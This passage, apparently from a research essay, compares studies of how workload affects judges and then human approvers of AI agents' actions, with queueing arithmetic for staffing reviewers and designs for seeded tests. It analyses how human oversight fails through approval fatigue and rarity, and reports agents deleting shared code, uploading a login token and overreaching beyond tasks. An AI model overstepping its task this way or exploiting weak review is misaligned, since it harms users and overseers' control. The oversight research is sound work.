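This is too imprecise to count against Huang's result. Only four of the courts gained four or more judges at once, and two of those did so in 1974. New judges may also have different views from the old ones, so the reversal rate could change after an expansion for reasons unrelated to workload. When Howell changed his definition of a large expansion, the estimated effect sometimes became strongly negative.

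Another case points the same way as Huang's. In 1979 the Ninth Circuit set up a separate panel for bankruptcy appeals, which took some work away from its regular judges. In an analysis of individual opinions, its reversal rate then rose by 1.5 percentage points relative to other circuits (P = 0.04), but the rise was not significant in an analysis of yearly averages. Howell treats this result with caution because there are few circuits to compare.

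### Why reversals are a poor measure of error

Counting how often decisions are overturned on appeal is rarely a workable way to find out whether busy officials make more mistakes. In the years that Engel and Weinshall studied, only 1.1% to 1.5% of Israeli small claims led to an appeal. Their whole sample included just two appeals, so they could not use appeals to judge accuracy.

People who appeal also differ from those who don't. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and the appeal body never makes a mistake. If 60 of the wrongly refused claimants and 90 of the correctly refused ones appeal, 60 of 150 appeals succeed, or 40%. The next year, a charity encourages people to appeal, and the number of correctly refused claimants who do so rises to 240. If nothing else changes, only 60 of 300 appeals succeed, or 20%. The success rate has halved, but 10% of the office's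 refusals were wrong in both years.

The success rate also depends on who judges the appeals. If the appeal body in the first year had been so busy that it overturned only 40 of the 60 wrong decisions, the rate would have been 27%, and the office would have looked better than it was. If Huang is right, this can happen in practice. When a surge of cases reaches both the lower court and the appeals court, the lower court may make more mistakes while the appeals court overturns fewer of them.

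Appeals over disability benefits reveal only wrongful refusals, because nobody appeals against an award to someone who can work. An official who approved every claim would therefore never have a decision overturned. The claimant's condition may also have changed by the time of the appeal. Hoynes and colleagues report that the whole process takes nearly two years on average, and claimants often add new medical evidence during it. A judge can therefore approve a claim that an examiner was right to refuse.

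Warshawsky and Marchand also infer that judges should seldom disagree with state examiners, because the SSA's own checks found the examiners right more than 97% of the time. But an examiner can be right about nearly all claims and still be wrong about a fair number of the refusals that claimants appeal. A judge with newer evidence may also reach a different answer without either of them having made a mistake.

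Even the overall reversal rate depends on which decisions someone counts. Howell cites research in which fewer than 10% of American appeals succeeded, but the rate in his own collection was 27%. Courts are more likely to publish an opinion when they overturn a decision, so a collection with many published opinions will overrepresent reversals.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring how consistent decisions are. If two officials would decide the same claim differently, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Engel and Weinshall mention a 2018 study by Norris in which judges' rulings were less consistent when caseloads were high. But judges who all become too strict in the same way would still look consistent.

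A random review of decisions is better if it includes both approvals and refusals and the reviewers don't know how busy the judge was. The SSA has carried out random reviews before, and retirements already create busy periods that have little to do with the merits of the claims. Reviewing a random sample of cases from just before and after a retirement would show whether the extra refusals were mistakes.

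## Do people who approve AI agents' actions catch fewer dangerous ones as requests pile up?

Someone who supervises an AI agent often decides in seconds, while a disability judge may have three hours for a case. The agent proposes a command, such as deleting a folder or sending a file, and waits until a person allows or refuses it. Claude Code is a tool in which Anthropic's AI model Claude writes and runs software. Its manual mode requires a person's approval for most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

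Most requests are routine and people approve them by default, but missing a dangerous one can do serious harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, lists accidents inside the company. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of shared code. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster. Anthropic says constant clicking leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

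### One dangerous command for each tester

The main evidence that the number of requests matters comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

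Only 143 testers (13.6%, 95% CI 11.6% to 15.8%) refused. Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews commands in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had refused. Anthropic also reports that its users approve 97% of requests in ordinary work, but most of those requests were probably safe.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The decline is steep but explains few of the misses. If all the testers had refused at the early rate, about 179 would have refused instead of 143, and 83% of the dangerous commands would still have got through instead of 86%. Testers were therefore missing most dangerous commands before many requests had piled up, unless "early", which Anthropic doesn't define, already includes dozens of requests.

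### How far can the decline be trusted?

Each tester was shown only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers each figure is based on, or whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

The table shows how much the size of the late group matters, assuming that exactly 5% refused.

| Testers in the late group | Refusals | 95% interval for the refusal rate |
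|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1% to 24% |
| 100 | 5 | 2% to 11% |
| 300 | 15 | 3% to 8% |

If there were only 20 late testers, their true rate could easily be the same as the early one. The late group can't have been much larger than 300, because the overall rate would then be below 13.6% even if the other testers had refused 17% of the time. Calculating an interval for the decline requires the number of testers and refusals in each group. Knowing when each tester met the dangerous command and what they did would be better still, because the result would then not depend on a cutoff at 50.

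If the position wasn't random, the late testers may also have been less careful to begin with. Someone who approves everything without reading it gets through more requests in a session than someone who studies each one. Suppose careful testers always refuse 20% of dangerous commands and careless ones always refuse 2%. If five in six early testers are careful but only one in six late testers are, the refusal rate falls from 17% to 5% without anyone's attention fading. A shift that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the decline. Choosing the position at random would prevent this, provided every session was long enough to reach the late positions.

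The late commands could also have been harder to recognise as dangerous. This is less likely because auto mode blocked about the same share however long the session had lasted, but a command that a program recognises easily may not be easy for a person to recognise.

Even a real decline might reflect only a higher threshold for refusing requests. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused ordinary requests. If that rate had fallen from 3% to 0.5% while the share of dangerous requests caught fell from 17% to 5%, d′, which measures how well testers distinguished dangerous requests from ordinary ones, would have stayed at about 0.9.

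The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose by approving a destructive command. It is unclear how familiar they were with shell commands, because the post calls them professional testers, while a chart caption quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls them developers. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. But the same post still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which makes most sense if a careful person with something at stake does much better than the testers did.

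### Fatigue, habituation or an expectation of safety?

Anthropic calls the problem fatigue, which could mean decision fatigue or a vigilance decrement. But people could also catch fewer dangerous commands without being tired.

One possible reason is habituation, which means responding less to something the more it recurs. A user who has dismissed the same dialog box 50 times may click before reading it, even if she isn't tired. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which people gave little thought to accepting consent dialogues that resembled familiar boilerplate.

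People may also learn that danger is rare, which can make them miss more of it. In a 2005 experiment that imitated baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of everyday objects. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggested that people mainly raise their threshold for reporting a target and lose little of their ability to recognise one.

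Every safe request gives a user more reason to expect that the next one will be safe too. If she starts with no idea how common dangerous requests are, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in n + 2 chance that the next request is dangerous after n safe ones. That is 1 in 7 after five safe requests and 1 in 52 after 50. Reading less carefully can therefore be a sensible response to experience, even though it could lead her to approve a command that wipes a disk.

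Under all three explanations, reviewers would catch fewer dangerous commands as requests pile up, so a decline wouldn't be evidence for one over the others. An experiment could distinguish between them by changing one thing before the dangerous command appears.

| Change | If the cause is fatigue | If it is habituation | If it is an expectation of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rest away from the screen | Catches recover | Catches partly recover | No change |
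| A new layout for the request | No change | Catches recover | No change |
| More dangerous commands among the earlier requests, with feedback | No change | Little change | Catches rise |

Real results would be less clear. A new layout might make people suspect that something is wrong, so the researchers would have to vary the layout of harmless requests too. They would also need about 105 testers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%, and about 320 in each for the same chance of detecting a partial recovery from 5% to 11%.

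According to Anthropic's post, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This counts against general tiredness as the whole explanation, because tired people should approve plans readily too. The difference would fit habituation, since plans come up less often and are more varied. Developers may also reject a plan just to improve it.

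### Experiments outside Anthropic

Independent experiments have found higher catch rates, though they included many more bad requests. Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 volunteers 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and, several steps later, requests approval to send the auditor that file without mentioning the invoices. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so a reviewer can catch the problem only by knowing about the earlier copying.

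Volunteers who saw a conventional request with a short description approved 55% of the unsafe actions. Those whose interface stated what the action would lead to and linked this to the earlier steps approved 24%. This second group also approved slightly fewer sound actions (86% against 92%), but their d′, which measures how well people tell unsafe actions from sound ones, was higher (about 1.8 against 1.3), so they weren't just more suspicious. Their median time per decision was 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the first group.

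Most of the improvement came from having more information. A plain chronological log of the same facts cut unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the difference between the log and the new interface could be due to chance. Some misses therefore have little to do with how many requests a reviewer has already seen, because even a rested reviewer can't catch a problem that the request doesn't show.

In the other experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the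 task required.

For another 44 people, an AI model filtered the requests. It allowed eight harmless actions itself and passed on the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. These people saw fewer requests, most of them overreach, and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8. If the main problem were workload or expecting requests to be safe, they should have caught more overreach. But they blocked 53.9% of it, slightly less than the people who saw all 18 requests, though the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps they assumed the filter would deal with anything serious.

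Some approvals in this experiment were not mistakes. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Only 7 let it publicly announce that the user was travelling.

In Hossain's experiment, half the requests were bad, and people using the conventional prompt caught 45% of the bad ones. In Yan's, 39% were bad, and people caught about 60% of them. In Anthropic's, each session had only one bad request, and people caught 13.6% of them. These results roughly fit the prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. But the tasks, the people and the kinds of danger also differed, so the comparison can't show that rarity caused the difference.

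Neither independent experiment lasted long enough to test for a decline like the one Anthropic reported. Yan also spread the overreach through the day so that it would not cluster at the end. But at eight seconds per request, a user can decide 50 requests in less than seven minutes. Deciding alone would hardly exhaust anyone that quickly, though the work between requests might.

### Code reviewers with twice the work

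Code reviewers also approve or refuse what AI has produced, but they have hours or days to do it. Programmers submit each change as a pull request, which colleagues can read before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to review.

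The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on 39% of pull requests before the change and 21% by the end. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number with a human comment still rose by about two thirds, a little faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have kept doing a fixed amount of close review and approved more of the rest without it, although someone can also read a change carefully and find nothing to say.

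The company's usual measures of quality barely reflected this. Developers merged 85% of pull requests into the program at the end of the period, down from 91% at the start, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. He and colleagues point out that the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once the reviewers who decide what to merge have become more lenient or an AI tool has replaced them.

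A flat revert rate doesn't show that review was as good as before, either. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 submitted changes are faulty and reviewers catch 80, so 20 get through. If better AI tools then reduce faulty changes to 40 and busier reviewers catch only 20 of those, 20 still get through. The revert rate stays the same, although reviewers now catch 50% of faulty changes instead of 80%. The rate would also stay the same if twice as many faults got through but developers noticed half the share they did before, which could happen when fewer people have read the code.

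He and colleagues therefore claim only that they found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality. They also looked for follow-up repairs and found that, in the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. But this test would miss faults that took longer to surface or that somebody else repaired. Reviewers were still engaging with AI-written code. It drew about 9% more human comments than other code by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from its first human review to a merge.

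Studies of public code repositories also disagree about how closely people review AI-written changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones, yet commented more on those from four of the five agents. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. In data from 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests than for others. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may have produced it. None of these comparisons separates busy reviewers from less busy ones, so they can't show how a heavier load affects the same person.

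### Turning the requests off

Users who get too many requests can also turn on automatic approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the agent had acted on automatic approval. Some users had accepted the risk because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31 cases, the request contained too little information, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do. Accident reports can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

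Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses approval requests, and many users have turned off requests for certain commands. These users may have learned that the commands are safe, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval can also reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get work done.

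The share of dangerous requests that people refuse is therefore higher than the share of dangerous actions they stop. If they refuse 13.6% of the dangerous commands they see, but a quarter of all dangerous commands occur in sessions without approval requests, they stop only about 10% of the total.

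## How many approval requests should one reviewer be given?

An organisation that pays people to approve agents' actions can start with the length of their working day. The number of reviewers it needs is

reviewers = (requests per hour × hours per request) ÷ target utilisation,

where utilisation is the share of a reviewer's paid time that she spends deciding cases. Suppose agents send 2,400 requests in eight hours, or 300 an hour, and a reviewer needs 1.5 minutes (0.025 hours) for each. The requests then keep 300 × 0.025 = 7.5 people busy all day. At a target utilisation of 80%, the organisation needs 7.5 ÷ 0.8 = 9.4 people, so it has to employ 10. The same arithmetic allows one reviewer up to 256 requests a day (480 minutes × 0.8 ÷ 1.5). With only six people at 80% utilisation, each request would get 58 seconds.

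A reviewer can fit 256 requests into a day, but that may be more than they can judge well. The figure also depends entirely on the 1.5 minutes allowed for each request. In Hossain's experiment, people who saw a conventional request took a median of 16 seconds per decision and approved 55% of the unsafe actions. A manager who used their 16 seconds in the formula would conclude that two people could handle all 2,400 requests. The time per request should come from a test of how long people need to catch harmful requests, rather than how long they take now.

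### Why a team needs idle time

Suppose a reviewer who can decide 40 requests an hour has fallen ten behind. At 80% utilisation, 32 new requests arrive each hour, so she clears eight of the old ones an hour and catches up in 75 minutes. At 95%, 38 arrive and she needs five hours. In the simplest queueing model, one reviewer handles requests that arrive at random and vary randomly in length. The average wait is the average time per request multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is utilisation. At 1.5 minutes per request, the wait is 6 minutes at 80% utilisation, 13.5 minutes at 90% and 28.5 minutes at 95%.

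Reviewers who share a queue can work closer to full capacity, because a request waits only when all of them are busy. The table extends the model to the 2,400 requests.

| Reviewers | Utilisation | Average wait, one shared queue | Average wait, a separate queue for each reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94% | 2.4 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| 9 | 83% | 31 seconds | 7.5 minutes |
| 10 | 75% | 11 seconds | 4.5 minutes |
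| 11 | 68% | 5 seconds | 3.2 minutes |

Seven people could decide only 280 requests an hour, so about 160 would be waiting by the end of the day. Real waits are likely to be longer than those in the table if agents send their requests in bursts. A shared queue also has a drawback that the model leaves out. A reviewer who gets requests from many people's agents knows less about what each user wanted, and she can recognise some harmful requests only if she knows what the agent did earlier.

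These calculations justify a utilisation target only in terms of waiting time. None of the reviewer studies described so far identified a level of utilisation above which accuracy falls.

### What happens when work piles up

The formula treats the time per request as fixed, but people often work faster when they are busy. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, measured this at a large American teaching hospital, starting with about 17,000 trips by the staff who move patients around the building. When load (the share of these transporters who were busy) rose by 20%, trips became about 3% faster. But after four hours in which load was 10 percentage points above its expected level, trips took about 0.9% longer. The hospital kept no usable record of the transporters' mistakes, so the data don't show whether hurrying caused any.

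If reviewers responded in the same way as transporters, a 20% rise in requests would take the ten people in the example from 75% to about 87% utilisation. They would absorb little of the extra work by hurrying, so the queue would grow. But reviewers can speed up much more than transporters, because they can approve a request in a second without reading it. The queue at an approval desk might therefore hardly grow, and a manager could take this as a sign that the team was coping.

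Kc and Terwiesch studied quality using records of 2,740 patients in the hospital's heart and chest surgery unit. Deaths in hospital were significantly associated with overwork, meaning load above its usual level over the previous week, but not with load itself. A rise of 10 percentage points in overwork went with about 2.2 more deaths per 100 patients, compared with an average of 6.8. (The abstract reports this as a 2% increase in the likelihood of death, but the calculation in the paper gives percentage points.) The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 7% to 90% higher odds of death. Kc and Terwiesch adjusted for 19 medical risk factors, but unusually ill patients could still explain both the overwork and the deaths. The result suggests that a week of heavy work could do more harm than one busy day, but it does not show how much heavy work a reviewer can take.

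*Past the Point of Speeding Up* also found that hospital staff can speed up only so far. As a hospital fills, patients' stays first get longer, then shorter as staff work harder, then longer again once staff can no longer compensate. The study estimated that its hospitals could have saved up to $138 million over 23 months by bringing in flexible staff at busy times. Faster work can also be less complete. Powell, Savin and Savva (2012), in *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement*, found that a trauma department earned less per patient when its physicians were overworked, which they linked to how often patients received a "high-severity" status.

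Airport screening is more like approving requests, because screeners look for rare threats among many harmless bags. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) found that the 22 baggage screeners whose detection declined only under a high workload also inspected each image faster at those times. Relying on reviewers to hurry through busy periods could therefore cause them to miss more harmful requests.

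### How the catch rate changes the plan

Waiting times don't show how many harmful requests reviewers miss. Suppose 12 of the 2,400 requests are harmful. The table compares two kinds of reviewer, each at a lower and a higher load. The first pair of miss rates comes from Anthropic's testers. In the second pair, the lower-load rate is an invented 10%, and the higher-load rate is 10% multiplied by 2.58/1.59, the ratio of recorded errors on larger neuroradiology shifts to those on smaller ones.

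| Reviewer | Catch rate | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, early in a session | 17% | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Testers, after 50 or more requests | 5% | 0.6 | 11.4 |
| Careful reviewer, lower load | 90% | 10.8 | 1.2 |
| Careful reviewer, higher load | 84% | 10.1 | 1.9 |

These are sensitivity tests, not forecasts, and they show how much a result changes when one assumption changes. The testers had nothing at stake, and the radiology ratio may partly reflect how often colleagues noticed mistakes on busy shifts.

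A planner should look first at the starting catch rate, because it can matter much more than its decline. The decline lets through 1.4 more harmful requests a day in the first pair and 0.7 more in the second. Before any decline, the two reviewers differ by 8.8 a day. An organisation that doesn't know its reviewers' starting catch rates can't tell whether a lower caseload is worth paying for.

### Which findings can supply a number?

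Some sound studies indicate only whether a heavier workload is likely to help or harm, which gives a planner no number to use. Others give a wide range that is still good enough for a sensitivity test.

| Finding | What a planner can take from it |
|---|---|
| Testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more requests | A direction, and a pessimistic range for the catch rate |
| Neuroradiologists had more recorded errors per study on larger shifts | A direction, and a range of 1 to 1.6 times as many misses |
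| Radiologists had more major misses at double speed | A direction, and a very wide range (1.1 to 6.3 times as many) if time per case halves |
| Patent examiners granted more weak patents when they had less time | A direction |
| Airport screeners hurried and caught fewer threats at high load | A direction |
| Mammogram readers recalled fewer women later in a session | A direction for the decision threshold |
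| Swedish nurses decided much the same late in a shift as early | A range close to zero for hours worked, but none for misses |
| Disability judges approved slightly fewer claims when caseloads rose | Nothing about errors |
| Parole boards granted fewer requests late in a session | Nothing |
| Researchers or officials proposed limits of 26 scans a shift or 600 benefits cases a year | Nothing |

The cutoff of 26 studies a shift is not a limit for approvals, because it is uncertain even for radiology and the work is very different. At about 15 minutes each, 26 studies take six and a half hours, while 26 approvals at 1.5 minutes each take 39 minutes. Converting the cutoff into minutes would give 260 approvals, which is close to the 256 above only by coincidence. The conversion would make sense only if errors depended on minutes worked and not on the number of decisions or the time for each,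 which the radiology data can't show.

The parole curve supplies no number because it shows how often boards granted requests and not how often they were wrong.

### How an organisation can measure its own curve

No published figure fits, so the organisation has to test its own reviewers. It can use seeded tests, which are requests with a known right answer placed among real ones. Airport screening does the same with simulated threats, and Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to earlier proposals for testing radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

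*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends the same for people who oversee AI agents. It also advises organisations to set a maximum load for each reviewer and to track approvals per hour, time per decision, how long requests have been waiting and how often reviewers override an agent. It leaves the maximum to the organisation.

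Software should place harmful test requests at random points in the queue and make sure that approving one has no effect. If a supervisor adds them whenever she has time, they may cluster in quiet periods, and reviewers may learn when to expect them. The software should also assign real requests to reviewers at random and shuffle their order where urgency allows. Otherwise one reviewer may get the hard cases, or the hard cases may come late in the day.

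Some tests should be safe requests that look alarming, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every harmful one. For example, the 125 agent actions in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) include deleting a folder of downloaded code packages, which sounds destructive but is harmless because the developer can download them again. The team should also agree on the right answers beforehand, because it can't count misses if its members disagree about which requests are harmful. When Turan had an AI model play three kinds of reviewer and label the same actions, the pragmatic one called 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that.

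The software should record how long each decision takes as well as its outcome, because an average time can hide many instant approvals. These times also show whether reviewers hurry when the queue grows, although a long time doesn't prove that the reviewer was reading.

Comparing early and late tests measures the effect of time on task. To measure the effect of caseload, the organisation has to vary it, for example by randomly assigning each reviewer 150, 250 or 350 requests each day. During this trial, it shouldn't let reviewers choose how many requests to take from a shared queue, because those who read least would take the most requests.

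How many tests does it need? Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% in the first half of the day to 80% in the second, at the usual 5% significance level. The approximate number for each half is

7.85 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196,

or about 400 tests in total. At 12 tests a day, that takes 33 working days. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take about 680 tests in each half, or 114 working days. The team should state in advance the drop it wants to detect. If it looks for any difference after two weeks, it will probably find nothing or mistake chance for a decline. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, so an organisation with only two or three reviewers can't be confident that the result would hold for new ones.

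Twelve tests a day would double the share of harmful requests from 0.5% to 1%. Because of the prevalence effect, reviewers may catch a larger share of harmful requests than they would without the tests. Testing at the same rate at every caseload should largely preserve the comparison between caseloads, even if the tests inflate each catch rate.

Reid and colleagues suggest another comparison. People first judge a set of past cases with plenty of time and resources, and the organisation then checks how many of the same problems reviewers catch at their normal load. The difference is an estimate of how many problems reviewers miss because of their working conditions. Problems that people miss even with plenty of time call for better training or more information rather than a smaller caseload.

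### Caps, breaks, longer times or fewer requests?

Several studies suggest that accuracy falls under a heavier load, which gives some support for capping the number of requests per reviewer. But no study shows where to set the cap, and a low one is expensive. Limiting everyone to 50 requests a day would take 48 reviewers. If people caught 17% of harmful requests up to the 50th and 5% after that, these 48 would stop about two of the 12 harmful requests a day. At the same rates, ten reviewers with 240 requests each would stop 0.9, so the 38 extra people would catch about one more a day. A break might restore the higher rate for much less money, but Anthropic's figures don't show whether it does.

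The evidence for breaks is mixed. European rules require airport screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes, but *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) found no decline in performance over an hour of simulated screening, with or without ten-minute breaks. The breaks did reduce distress, which is a reason to offer them anyway. Longer sessions look riskier. In *Temporal effects in a security inspection task*, certified screeners who worked for four hours or 1,000 images caught fewer threats after the first hour and spent less time searching each image, although their ability to tell threats from harmless items apparently stayed the same.

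Breaks also reduce the spare time that keeps queues short. Ten minutes an hour takes 80 minutes out of an eight-hour day, so the ten reviewers in the example go from being busy for 75% of the day to being busy for 90% of the time that remains. Adding breaks without adding people may therefore cause the hurry that the breaks were meant to prevent.

Giving reviewers more time has better support, at least where they now have too little. The patent studies and the experiment on double-speed reading suggest that large cuts in time do harm, but neither shows that more time keeps helping once reviewers have enough. Allowing two minutes per request would raise the number of reviewers needed from 10 to 13. A timer that disables the approve button for the first 30 seconds would be cheaper, but reviewers may look away until it runs out, and none of the studies here tested one.

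Extra time also helps only if reviewers know what to look for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and missed hidden defects while feeling confident. They ran generic checks and didn't look for evidence of specific faults. A clearer display doesn't always solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Hossain's interface did help, but it also supplied missing facts. A manager who sees faster decisions after a redesign should therefore check the catch rate before raising the caseload.

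Sending people fewer requests is the most promising change, if something else checks the rest well. At the 89% catch rate in Anthropic's test, its automatic reviewer would stop 10.7 of the 12 harmful requests, compared with 2 for the testers at their best. The benefit comes from the automatic check. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer requests because of a filter were no better at catching the remaining problems. An organisation can also run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that prevents dangerous actions, so that people have fewer requests to approve. Anthropic calls this safe but laborious to maintain, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

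How much review an agent needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For 2,400 actions, if each review takes 1.5 minutes, the first system would need four reviewers and the second would need three.

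*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) shows that when reviewers are scarce, they should get the cases where they improve most on the AI system's accuracy, which are not always the hardest cases. Suppose an AI system judges one kind of request correctly 60% of the time and a person 65%, while for another kind the figures are 85% and 99%. If errors of both kinds do equal harm, the person should get the second kind, where she prevents 14 errors per 100 requests instead of 5. For approvals, the organisation would also have to weight each error by its consequences.

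The length of the queue can matter too. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a system that sends a case to an expert only if the expected penalty for an AI error exceeds the combined penalty for the review and the extra waiting. If an error has a penalty of 100 and a review has a penalty of 2 when the queue is empty, the system sends every case with more than a 2% chance of error. If congestion raises the review penalty to 10, it sends only cases above 10%. That is reasonable for answering customers' questions, but for an action that could destroy data, it would relax the check because reviewers were busy. Reid and colleagues recommend responding to overload more safely by slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers.

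The model by Saketos and colleagues also assumes that experts are always right. Two other projects drop that assumption. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, 2026) trained a system to assign images to simulated people whose accuracy first rises with workload and then falls. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes until she reaches a set capacity, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request until she catches only 20% of dangerous actions. With a capacity of 25 requests, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system sent her every request, and 42% when it sent her only the riskiest 64%.

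So a system could become less safe by asking for approval more often. But Turan says this result follows from the fatigue he assumed. His model also has a fresh reviewer catching everything, whereas Anthropic's testers started at 17%. Neither simulation establishes how many requests one reviewer should be given, though an organisation that had measured its own reviewers' fatigue curve could use it in either model.

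Whatever the method, someone has to check the requests that reviewers don't see. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system gets feedback on an AI judgement only when an expert reviews the case, so a mistaken belief that some kind of request is safe can persist. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes that analysts in fraud departments audit randomly chosen cases and continue to decide cases themselves in any group where the audits don't yet support automation.

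For approvals, such an audit needs careful reviewers. If they check 3,000 automatically approved requests and find none harmful, the organisation can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% are harmful, as long as the reviewers would have caught every harmful request. If they would have caught only 17% of harmful requests, the organisation can be equally confident only that fewer than 0.6% are harmful. That is no reassurance, because 0.5% of the requests in the example were harmful before anyone filtered them.
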